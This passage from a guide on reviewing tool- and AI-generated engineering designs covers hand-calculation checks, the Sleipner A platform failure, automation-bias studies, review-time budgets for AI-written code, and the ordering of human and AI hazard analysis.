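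## Checking a design that a tool has produced

When a design has no proof, gate or qualified tool behind it, an engineer has to check the output itself. The order of the checks matters, because a reviewer who reads the tool's answer first may start looking for reasons why it is right (a form of automation bias). A workable order is:

1. Write down the expected answer before opening the output. A rough range will do, with a note of where the design should be under most strain.
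2. Compare the dimensions, units, materials, loads and supports in the tool with the requirement itself. The tool's report only repeats what went in.
3. Do a simplified calculation of the most important results, including some at places that the tool did not pick out as critical.
4. Change one input, predict how the result should move, and run the tool again.
5. Look for what is absent, using a list of the loads, parts and kinds of failure that mattered in earlier designs of the same type.
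6. Record each disagreement, who settled it and how. An unexplained disagreement should hold up the design even if the tool's figure is the more cautious one, because it means that somebody has misunderstood something.

### A beam with the wrong supports

Suppose a floor beam spans 6 m and carries an evenly spread load of 10 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), roughly a tonne on each metre. The beam is simply supported, meaning that its ends rest on supports and can rotate freely. The bending moment, the turning effect that bends the beam, is greatest at midspan:

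M = wL² / 8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kN·m

where w is the load per metre and L the span. The reviewer writes down 45, opens the tool's report and finds 15. A beam whose ends cannot rotate has a midspan moment of wL²/24, which is exactly 15, so the likely explanation is that the model has fixed ends.

| | Ends free to rotate, as required | Ends fixed, as modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Moment at midspan | 45 kN·m | 15 kN·m |
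| Moment at each end | 0 | 30 kN·m, bending the other way |
| Force on each support | 30 kN | 30 kN |
| Sag at midspan | Five times as much | One fifth as much |

If a designer sized the beam for 15 kN·m, it would have to carry three times the moment it was designed for. If the designer noticed the 30 kN·m at the ends and sized the beam for that, it would still be overloaded by 50%.

Some sensible checks would not expose this error. The supports carry the full 60 kN whether the ends are fixed or free, so adding up the forces shows nothing wrong. Doubling the load also doubles the moment in both cases. Freeing the ends in the model does expose the error, because the moment rises from 15 to 45 kNm, and it would not change if the ends were already free.

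Doubling the load can reveal other mistakes. If the moment rose from 45 to 85 instead of 90, then 5 of the original 45 must have come from a load that did not double. That load could be the beam's own weight, which would be fine, or a number that someone typed in and forgot.

The hand calculation also has blind spots:

- If the true load is 15 kN/m and the requirement wrongly gives 10, the reviewer and a correct model will agree on 45. The right answer is 67.5.
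- The formula covers bending only. The beam could still buckle sideways, vibrate, crack after years of repeated loading or fail at a connection.
- A difference of a few per cent would not stand out, since the formula leaves out small details of the real beam.
- The reviewer may be wrong about the supports. If the builder welds the beam to very stiff columns, the ends will hardly rotate, and the connections will have to resist a moment that the hand calculation puts at zero.

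The last possibility is why the reviewer should look at the connection drawing before correcting the model.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the construction company Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord near Stavanger. It was preparing to fit the deck for Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company. The 22 people on board heard a bang and then rushing water. They all got off, but the base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the value of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

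The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. The small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater, which pressed on their walls. Each wall acted much like the floor beam turned on its side, with water pressure as the load. The dangerous force was shear, which tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next and is greatest at the wall's ends.

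The engineers had calculated the forces with a finite element model of 23,000 elements. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the model gave only 53% of the correct shear where the wall failed. The error was partly due to the coarse, distorted mesh. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, repeated the analysis on a simplified tricell. With distorted elements like the original ones, the shear calculated from the stresses was wrong by about 62% at the end of the wall.

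NAFEMS also found that the way engineers extract a result from a model affects its accuracy. With regular elements, the forces at the element corners gave exactly the right shear even on the coarsest mesh. Adding up the stresses across the wall gave answers that still differed by about 20% on the finest mesh, depending on which side of the section the engineer took the stresses from. A reviewer should therefore ask how the engineer extracted a figure as well as what inputs the model used.

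The design rules made things worse by overestimating the wall's strength. Collins and colleagues compare the depths of water involved:

| Depth of water pressing on the wall | Meaning |
|---|---|
| About 65 m | The wall failed |
| 70 m | The wall had to withstand this safely |
| 105 m | The wall should not have failed before this, with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | The 1977 Norwegian concrete code predicted failure |

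The reinforcement was also inadequate. Stirrups, the steel bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below the place where the wall failed. Straight bars about a metre long, with a plate on each end, crossed the corner but did not reach far enough into the walls. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing the stirrups upwards, or making the straight bars half a metre longer, would have let the wall withstand the pressure of about 20 m more water. The platform would probably then have survived that day, though still without the intended safety margin.

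Engineers had checked some of the design by hand. The software analysed several thousand places under several hundred combinations of load and selected the critical ones for them to check. Because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it did not select the ends of the tricell walls.

### What a hand calculation would have shown

The shear at the end of the wall is half the pressure times the span, just as each support of the floor beam carries half the load. Unlike the bending moment, it does not depend on how far the ends can rotate. NAFEMS used a span of 5 m in its simplified model. Under 70 m of seawater the pressure is about 700 kN per square metre, so for each metre of the wall's height

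V = pL / 2 = 700 × 5 / 2 = 1,750 kN

where p is the pressure. A model that gave 53% of this would have shown about 930 kN. A reviewer who had written down 1,750 would have had to ask why.

Correcting the shear might not have been enough to save the platform. The code overestimated the wall's strength, so a reviewer with the right shear figure could still have passed the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that the design would have been wrong even with correct forces, because the corner joint needed its own detailed analysis. But finding that the model had underestimated the shear by nearly half would have been a good reason to stop and re-examine that part of the structure.

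Finding and fixing the faults in the software would have taken a long time, and the gas field stood to lose perhaps $1 million a day in income. The engineers therefore designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods they had used for the first such platforms. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it. The deck went on successfully on 29 April 1993.

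### Where an approver could have stopped it

*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs the design from internal reports and interviews with the engineers. His account includes several points where an approver could have intervened.

Statoil wanted its own staff to spend less time reviewing the design than they had on earlier platforms. It hired Veritec, an outside verifier, but sent the firm only selected documents. An approver could have asked which parts of the design nobody outside the design team had checked.

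Veritec warned about long, narrow elements in the model. The team reviewed the irregular elements and corrected some, but left those in the tricells because their angles were within the limit in a software handbook and an earlier platform had used similar elements elsewhere. Neither reason showed that the calculated shear was right, and a short calculation at the end of one wall would have exposed the error.

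Tricell corners had cracked before, during construction of the Statfjord A platform, and later designs used bent bars across the corners to stop cracks from spreading. On Sleipner A the engineers replaced these with the straight bars, partly because the company had some left over. An approver who knew this could have asked for a separate check of the new detail.

The missing steel was hard to see. To make fewer drawings, the engineers drew a tricell with every type of bar and listed the number of bars at each level separately, with a zero where a type was absent. Someone who looked only at the drawing would have seen a fully reinforced wall. The engineers had considered putting a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the calculations showed, but decided against it because of the cost, the weight, the lack of space and their confidence in the software.

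Wackers argues that there was no error at the time, because no rule banned the irregular elements, each choice seemed sound to competent engineers, and investigators could see the mistakes only because they knew the result. This is a fair warning against calling the fault obvious, but a weaker argument against routine hand calculations, since a reviewer who calculates the shear for one wall of each type does not need to guess which will fail. Collins and colleagues recommend always doing these calculations, and observe that expensive and very formal quality checks had missed the errors.

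### How many errors experts find

Researchers have some measurements of how well expert review works in radiotherapy. A medical physicist normally checks each treatment plan before treatment begins, and researchers can plant errors in the plans to see which errors the physicist finds.

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that outlines the organs and plans the treatment for prostate cancer. A person still enters the dose and the safety margin around the target. The researchers generated 20 plans and deliberately entered wrong values for five of them. Five physicists, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all 20.

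The five physicists found 80% of the wrong doses and never questioned a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Two did not comment on margins at all, so they missed every error. The other three found every wrong margin but also objected to 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct ones. With that many false alarms, a department would soon have trouble telling which objections to act on.

The plans with wrong margins looked good because the software had met its dose targets for the region it was given. For the correct region, the median dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 gray (the unit of radiation dose) to 56.2, below the required 57. In half the plans, the region's name included the words "standard margin" or "non-standard margin", but this did not help reviewers catch the errors.

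The physicists did not have the form that listed the margin. With it, they could have compared 3 mm with the required 4 to 6 mm in a few seconds, instead of measuring a three-dimensional shape on a screen. Court and colleagues withheld the form because they thought reviewers might not look at it in practice. They favour preventing the error with default margins and a warning when someone changes them. The study was small and all the reviewers worked at one institution, so the percentages are rough.

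Earlier work found similar limits. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* cites a study by Gopan and colleagues in which physicists found 67% of the 113 errors in the plans they checked. It also cites Ford and colleagues, who reported that physicists find 63% of errors before treatment. Adding reviews by doctors and radiation therapists, and measurements of the radiation beam, raised the share to 97%. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes and incident reporting* describes a blinded study by Talcott and colleagues in which weekly group reviews found 55% of simulated errors.

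Ford's figures imply that the other checks caught about 92% of the errors the physicists missed. A second physicist repeating the same check would add less. If each physicist finds 63% of errors and their misses are independent, the second would catch 63% of what the first missed, and together they would find 1 − 0.37² = 86%. The true figure would probably be lower, because two physicists who both ignore margins will miss the same errors. This favours adding a different kind of check over repeating the first one.

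A checklist can also help. In the checklist study, one improved detection, but participants disliked its length. A much shorter version worked about as well.

Nobody should apply these percentages directly to bridges or control software. Still, when planning a review, expecting a third of the errors to get through seems more realistic than expecting one expert to find them all.

### Time as a safety quantity

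Engineers can calculate how long a review will take before it starts by dividing the amount of material by the speed at which people can check it carefully. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* tells organisers to use this calculation and to limit each inspection meeting to two hours. If too little time is available, they should change what the meeting covers.

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, in which developers reviewed their own work. When they reviewed 200 lines an hour or less, the developers found more than half of the defects in the code and nearly two thirds of those in the designs. Reviewing code written by someone else, or by an AI agent, may well take longer.

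Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows what this rate means for AI-written code. It is a tool for software developers and is not safety-critical. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated its roughly 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. At 200 lines an hour, one reading of 535,000 lines takes

535,000 / 200 = 2,675 hours

or about 67 working weeks for one person. To finish within the same 11 days, about 30 people would have to read for eight hours a day. Even this is too low, because the reviewers would need to read the new code, and the change added about 1,009,000 lines. That comes to about 5,050 hours.

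Reading faster does not solve the problem. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises staying below 500 lines an hour, and even at 500, the original 535,000 lines would take 1,070 hours. A full team inspection takes far longer, about 40 person-years for a million lines according to the University of Washington's *Inspection rate*.

Most developers have little time for these checks. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* and found that they reported spending a median of about three hours a week on review. At that rate, ten developers reading about 200 lines an hour would need 89 weeks to read 535,000 lines once. Nearly half of those surveyed expected to spend more time on review in five years, and many expected AI to give them more code to read.

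At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the change and looking for reasons it was wrong. Before accepting the new version, Sumner read much of the code beside the original, without trying to read all of it, and made sure that the new version passed an entire existing test suite of more than a million checks on all six platforms. The team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced.

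A careful reader could easily have missed one of them. A line looked almost the same in both languages, but in the new one the compiler removed it from the released version, along with a step the program needed. The development version still worked, so anyone who tested only that version could easily have missed the problem too.

Sumner also had an advantage that many approvers lack. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and its tests did not depend on the programming language. A team writing the first control program for a new machine has no earlier program or tests to check it against.

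### When review cannot keep up

Suppose four reviewers can each spend 20 hours a week on a program for four weeks. At 200 lines an hour, they can read 64,000 lines, or 12% of a program the size of the original Bun. The approver needs to know this before the tool starts, because most of the possible responses take planning.

The best option is often to reduce the amount of code that engineers must read carefully. If they can confine everything that affects safety to 20,000 lines, one reading takes 100 hours. Somebody must then show that the other 515,000 lines cannot interfere with those 20,000, for instance by overwriting their data or using up the processor's time. Tests or a formal proof can replace some of the manual checking for properties that engineers can state precisely.

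The company can also add reviewers, extend the schedule or have the tool produce less at a time. The schedule should allow time for a second inspection, since NASA calls for one when corrections have changed the work so much that the first is no longer reliable.

Reading a random sample takes less time. Reviewers can read five per cent of 535,000 lines in about 134 hours and get some idea of how many faults the rest contains. They will not have found those faults, so a sample can justify rejecting a program but is weak grounds for accepting one that could kill somebody.

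If none of this is possible, the approver can release only the part that people have checked, restrict the program to a test bench where a failure cannot hurt anyone, or refuse the release. To review the whole program in the same four weeks, the four reviewers would have to read about 1,670 lines an hour, more than eight times the rate that Kemerer and Paulk recommend. The review would produce a signed record, but NASA warns that an inspection given very little effort is very unlikely to have found most of the defects.

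## Over-reliance and who should analyse first

Writing down the expected bending moment of the floor beam before opening the report takes about a minute, but analysing the hazards of a whole machine before opening the AI's list can take a week. A company therefore needs to know how much analysing the hazards first improves the result.

### Two kinds of error

Both forms of automation bias, following wrong advice and missing what the aid omits, can occur in a single review. Suppose an AI agent lists 20 hazards for a cooling pump. One row wrongly states that a valve closes when it loses power, and the list leaves out the danger of the pump running dry. An engineer who relies on the list may accept the wrong row and overlook the missing hazard. The engineer could catch the first error by checking the valve's data sheet, but nothing in the list points to the second.

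Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and both kinds of error appeared in Skitka's simulated flying task. Siddique cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces the bias to how attention works rather than to mere carelessness. If that is right, telling engineers to be careful will not be enough.

### Expertise and training

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

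Experts do not always show so large an effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully. Experiments on online workers may therefore exaggerate the risk for a licensed engineer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and engineering designs are often hard to verify.

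Training people to recognise common reasoning errors has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two trials, neither involving AI. Such training reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals in one, but similar training did not help medical students in the other. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI. A specific warning is probably more useful than a general one. The engineer reviewing the footbridge knew what to look for because she knew that the agent sometimes put a support in the wrong place.

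### What recent studies measured

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and cites an experiment with 2,784 people. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and knew which were wrong.

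Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. For an approver, accepting a wrong load can bring down a bridge, while querying a correct one wastes an hour, so a company that wants engineers to object should make it easy for them to do so.

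The chance of a bonus did not improve accuracy, but workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The type of error mattered most:

- **Wrong digits:** workers caught 82%.
- **A figure from the wrong year or category:** they caught about 77%.
- **A figure that broke the rules for what counts:** they caught 31%.

The last kind is most like a beam model with the wrong supports. Every number is in the right place, and the reviewer has to understand the problem to see the mistake.

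In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people adjusted their trust in the right direction but by much less than the evidence suggested. Part of the gap may come from doubts about their own ability to instruct the tool.

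Failures on simple diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than failures on complex ones, although an engineer might reasonably worry more about an agent that confuses millimetres with metres than about one that struggles with an unusual joint. The experiment, however, measured willingness to use a tool, not the ability to catch its errors.

Neither experiment recruited engineers. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) deals with engineers' work, but it is a conceptual paper with no participants or data. It lists 12 ways to rely too much on an agent that tests software. An engineer might accept the agent's choice of what to test, trust the expected results it wrote, or assume it will ask for help when it needs to. In one scenario, an agent reports no failures in an industrial control system, but it has tested the inputs only one at a time.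 The list is useful for planning a review, but it does not show how often these mistakes happen.

### Developers who started from an AI's list

The best evidence from engineers comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They had 29 software developers, 28 of them working professionals, carry out 72 reviews of short programs with planted faults. The developers worked unaided in a third of the reviews. In another third they started from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, now an old model. In the rest they started from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

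| | No list | ChatGPT's list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults already on the list (average) | None | 42% | 100% |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's list gave developers 42% of the faults at the start, yet they found no more in total than unaided developers. If they had searched for the other 58% as effectively as people working alone, they would have found about half of those faults and reached 71% overall. Instead they found about 14% of them, or 8 of the 58 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the faults that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. The shortfall is still clear, and the developers' comments clustered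 on the lines that the list mentioned.

The list did not save time either. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and even developers with a complete and correct list had to read each point and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI's review only after the manual one.

Distrusting AI does not necessarily solve the problem. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. AI had written both, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one. There were signs of a bias towards the supposedly human fix, although most participants ignored the information. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of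 it falsely labelled as AI-written. Developers spent more time on the code with that label but did not scrutinise it more closely. An engineer can also distrust all 20 rows of a hazard list and still not think of a hazard missing from it, such as the pump running dry.

### The competence shadow

Siddique calls this narrowing of an engineer's thinking the "competence shadow". The term covers the hazards that an engineer fails to consider after reading an AI's analysis. The model has four causes, each with an assumed value for how much of the engineer's usual ability remains:

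- **Framing (0.8):** the engineer looks for hazards of the kinds already on the list.
- **Attention (0.3):** about 70% of the effort goes into checking the AI's rows, which leaves 30% for finding new ones.
- **Confidence (0.7):** the engineer drops some valid hazards because the AI did not find them.
- **Time (0.6):** managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule by 40%.

Multiplying these values gives *s* = 0.10. An engineer who reads the AI's list first would find only a tenth as many of the remaining hazards as the same engineer working alone.

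Let *h* be the share of all hazards that an engineer finds alone and *a* the share that the AI finds. Siddique compares four orders of work, using *h* = 0.85 and *a* = 0.65:

| Order of work | Share of hazards found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the list and one engineer reviews it | *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h* | 0.68 |
| *k* engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead engineer merges the lists | 1 − *rb* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)^*k* (1 − *a*) | 0.88 |
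| Engineers do the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references it | *h* × (1 − *ed*) | 0.84 |
| Engineer writes a list first, and the AI then looks for gaps | *h* + (1 − *h*) × *c* × (1 − *v*) × *a* | 0.90 |

In the second formula, *r* (0.3) is how strongly the analysts' blind spots overlap and *b* (0.4) is the chance that a shared blind spot hides a hazard. In the third, *e* (0.03) is the chance that some of the real analysis ends up in the AI's share of the work, and *d* (0.5) is the share of hazards this would affect. In the last, *c* (0.7) is the share of the AI's valid suggestions that the engineer accepts, and *v* (0.3) is how much the engineer's list narrows the AI's search.

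For the first order of work, the calculation is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer would have found 85% of the hazards alone, so starting from the AI's list loses 17 of every 100.

### Does the model hold up?

Siddique states that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering and offers them as illustrations. Recalculating the results also reveals some problems.

Reviewing the AI's list is at least as good as one engineer working alone when

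*a* ≥ *h*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sh*)

With Siddique's values this gives 0.84, not the 0.74 printed in the paper. An AI that scored 0.74 would bring the total to 0.76, well short of 0.85. The correction strengthens Siddique's case, because the AI must be nearly as good as the engineer for this order of work to break even.

The 0.88 for separate analysis is less convincing because it is for three engineers, while the other figures are for one. With one engineer, the formula gives 0.84, below the 0.85 that the engineer would achieve alone. This cannot be right, since the merged list contains everything the engineer found. The formula adds shared blind spots to the engineer's ordinary misses, so in effect the engineer finds only 78% of the hazards. With three engineers and no AI, it still gives 0.88, so the AI contributes almost nothing to that result.

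The most important problem concerns time. In the first order of work the engineer loses 40% of the schedule, but an engineer who goes first loses none. Siddique's description of the human-first order says that time pressure can affect it too, but the formula leaves this out. Giving both orders the same schedule changes the comparison:

| | AI first | Engineer first |
|---|---|---|
| Full schedule | 0.70 | 0.90 |
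| Schedule cut by 40% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

In this model, having the engineer analyse the design first helps only if the engineer has time to do it properly, so a manager who adopts this order but cuts the schedule gets no benefit.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues offers a rough check on *s*. Developers who started from ChatGPT's list found about 14% of the faults ChatGPT had missed, compared with 50% for unaided developers, so they kept about 28% of their usual ability rather than the assumed 10%. With that value, reviewing the AI's hazard list scores 0.73, and the AI would have to score 0.80 on its own for the review to match an engineer working alone. If the AI scores 0.65, *s* would have to be about 0.67 for the review to match the engineer. Siddique's warning about starting from the AI's list therefore holds even if there is a large error in the assumed values.

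It depends more on how good the AI is. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but left out situational details critical to the risk. The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 at assigning the standard risk classes. That score measures how well a model rates hazards, not how many it finds, so it cannot replace the 0.65. A company would have to estimate its own figure, for example by running the AI on old projects whose hazards are now well known.

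In Siddique's model, having the engineer review the AI's list becomes better than having the engineer analyse first once the AI finds more than about 91% of the hazards. This is partly because an engineer who goes first in the model rejects 30% of the AI's valid suggestions. AI models are improving quickly, so a company should repeat the comparison when it changes models.

### Making people decide first

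Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for steps that make people stop and think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "time-out" before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested over-reliance on AI advice with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

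| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. It did not improve accuracy across all questions, so workers who were forced must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports slowing people down in general more than making them decide first.

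Workers found the systems with forcing more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chooses a review procedure based on engineers' preferences may therefore pick one that catches fewer errors. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others.

Later results are mixed. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, each of whom checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing them. On the findings where experts were expected to agree most, those who recorded a diagnosis first did better when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Both groups took about 190 seconds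 per image on average.

Over all findings, the radiologists who went first were right 90% of the time, those who saw the AI's answers immediately 91%, and the AI alone 94%. The study was too small to establish these differences. Going first protected the radiologists from some of the AI's errors, but they then stuck to their own. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. They also rated its advice as less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

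Fogliato and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which deciding first improved predictions only marginally, and an earlier experiment of their own that found no difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Deciding first seems to reduce reliance on an AI's errors in some settings, but none of the experiments cited here shows a large gain in overall accuracy.

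However, most of these tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. A radiologist with 33 boxes to fill in considers every finding, whoever goes first. An engineer listing hazards has no such checklist, so who goes first can determine whether the engineer thinks of a hazard. The code-review experiment is therefore better evidence for open-ended work than the X-ray results.

### When the engineer should go first

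The case for having the engineer analyse before the AI is strongest when an omission could injure someone and no complete list exists to check the AI against. The engineer must also be able to do the analysis alone. The case is weak when a program can check the result or when a mistake would be easy to correct.

| Work | Who goes first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the hazards of a new infusion pump | Engineer, with a full analysis | Nothing in the AI's list would reveal a missing hazard |
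| Calculating the moment in a floor beam | Engineer, with a rough figure | It takes a minute and can expose a wrong model |
| Optimising the shape of a bracket | Engineer sets the loads and predicts the weak points; the tool finds the shape | A person cannot search thousands of shapes |
| Positioning 400 bolt holes | AI, followed by a deterministic gate | A program can measure every hole |
| Drafting the introduction to a report | AI | An editor can easily correct it |

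A full analysis takes a lot of an engineer's time. In Siddique's example, managers cut a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours once an AI writes the first draft. In the model, restoring the other 16 hours and having the engineer analyse first would raise the number of hazards found from 68 to 90 in every 100. With the value of *s* estimated from the code reviews, the gain is 17 hazards per 100 instead of 22. Either gain would easily justify two days' work on an infusion pump. For a large plant, the company could reserve the full analysis for the systems whose failure could kill someone.

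The AI can work from the same requirements at the same time as the engineer, provided that nobody opens the AI's list until the engineer has filed one. This also prevents the engineer's list from narrowing the AI's search, and doing so raises the result from 0.90 to 0.92 in Siddique's model.

When comparing the lists, the engineer should not drop a hazard just because the AI missed it, or dismiss the AI's additions to defend the original list. The radiologists were reluctant to change their diagnoses, so it may be better to have a second engineer, who has no first answer to defend, review the disagreements.

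Filing the first list also lets the company measure automation bias in its own work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, counts a case as automation bias when a pathologist's estimate was right when made alone but wrong when made with the AI's wrong advice. The company can count such cases among its engineers, along with the cases where the AI corrected an engineer's mistake and the valid hazards that only the engineer found. If engineers with enough time almost never find hazards that the AI missed in one kind of system, the company can stop paying for a full first analysis of such systems and resume it for a sample of projects whenever the AI changes.

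## What the design tool should give the approver

An approver who has filed an independent first answer needs something to compare it with. If the tool supplies only a finished bracket design and a message that every criterion has passed, the approver must either redo the work or trust the result.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues argue in *Meaningful human control* (2021) that a person's responsibility for an AI system should match that person's ability and authority to control it. They also want people and AI agents to represent the task in compatible ways. For the pump bracket, "2,000 N along −Y" is of little use to an approver who does not know which way the model's Y axis points. An arrow on the drawing is much easier to compare with a requirement for a sideways force.

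### Seven things to supply

| What the tool supplies | Error it helps expose | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and load cases | A force in the wrong direction, or a size that nobody chose | A long list looks complete, but a load that nobody thought of is not on it |
| The requirement behind each choice | A requirement that no part of the design serves | A link shows that someone cited the requirement, not that the design meets it |
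| Margins and sensitivity | A design that passes only if everything goes exactly to plan | A large margin means nothing if the model is wrong |
| Rejected alternatives, and why they lost | An objective or limit that ruled out a better design | The tool may list only weak rivals, or make up the reasons afterwards |
| Changes since the last version | A change that nobody asked for | A small change to the drawing can have a large effect |
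| What nobody has checked | A gap that two people each leave to the other | The tool can list only the kinds of gap that its makers foresaw |
| Provenance (who or what produced each part, from which inputs) | An outdated requirement or an unapproved version of the tool | A complete record can make a poor decision look careful |

The tool should mark its guesses and put them at the top of the list of assumptions. In the steel cube example, the 10 mm edge would have stood out if the script had labelled it as a value nobody had supplied.

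A margin is more useful when the tool also shows how sensitive it is to changes in the design. The stress in the 12 mm bracket arm is 167 MPa, about 7% below the limit of 180 MPa. But stress varies with the inverse square of the thickness, so if the workshop cuts the arm half a millimetre too thin, the stress rises to 181 MPa and exceeds the limit. An approver who sees "fails below 11.6 mm" next to a manufacturing tolerance of ±0.5 mm will notice the problem immediately. These figures don't help if the load is wrong. If the force were wrongly entered as pointing downward, for example, the tool would report that the same arm was 3.6 times as strong as it needed to be.

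A link to a requirement should bring up its text. In the automotive code described in *Generation and Verification*, comments cite requirements by number, and the wording is in a separate system. The coding assistant looks up the wording (for example, that engine speed must stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute) and gives it to the AI model. A reviewer would benefit from the same lookup, because comparing a limit in the code with the one in the requirement takes seconds.

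A list of changes should show changes in calculated results, such as loads, as well as changes in geometry. The change at the Hyatt sounded harmless when described as replacing one rod with two. It would have been hard to ignore if the list had also shown that the load on the fourth-floor connection rose from 20.3 to 40.7 kips.

For provenance, *Generation and Verification* recommends logging the instructions given to the AI, the background material, the model's identity and the reports from checking programs. Some of this will also go into the approval record.

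### Three brackets and no best one

An optimiser that returns a single "best" design has already settled how much one aim is worth compared with another. Suppose the bracket's arm is aluminium, and the engineer compares three thicknesses under the sideways force:

| Design | Thickness | Mass of arm | Stress | Limit divided by stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 mm | 104 g | 167 MPa | 1.08 |
| B | 14 mm | 121 g | 122 MPa | 1.47 |
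| C | 16 mm | 138 g | 94 MPa | 1.92 |

All three designs meet the requirement. The answer is A if the engineer asks for the lightest arm, B for the strongest arm weighing up to 125 g, and C if the limit must be at least 1.5 times the stress. The calculation is correct in each case, so the software could accurately label any of the three optimal.

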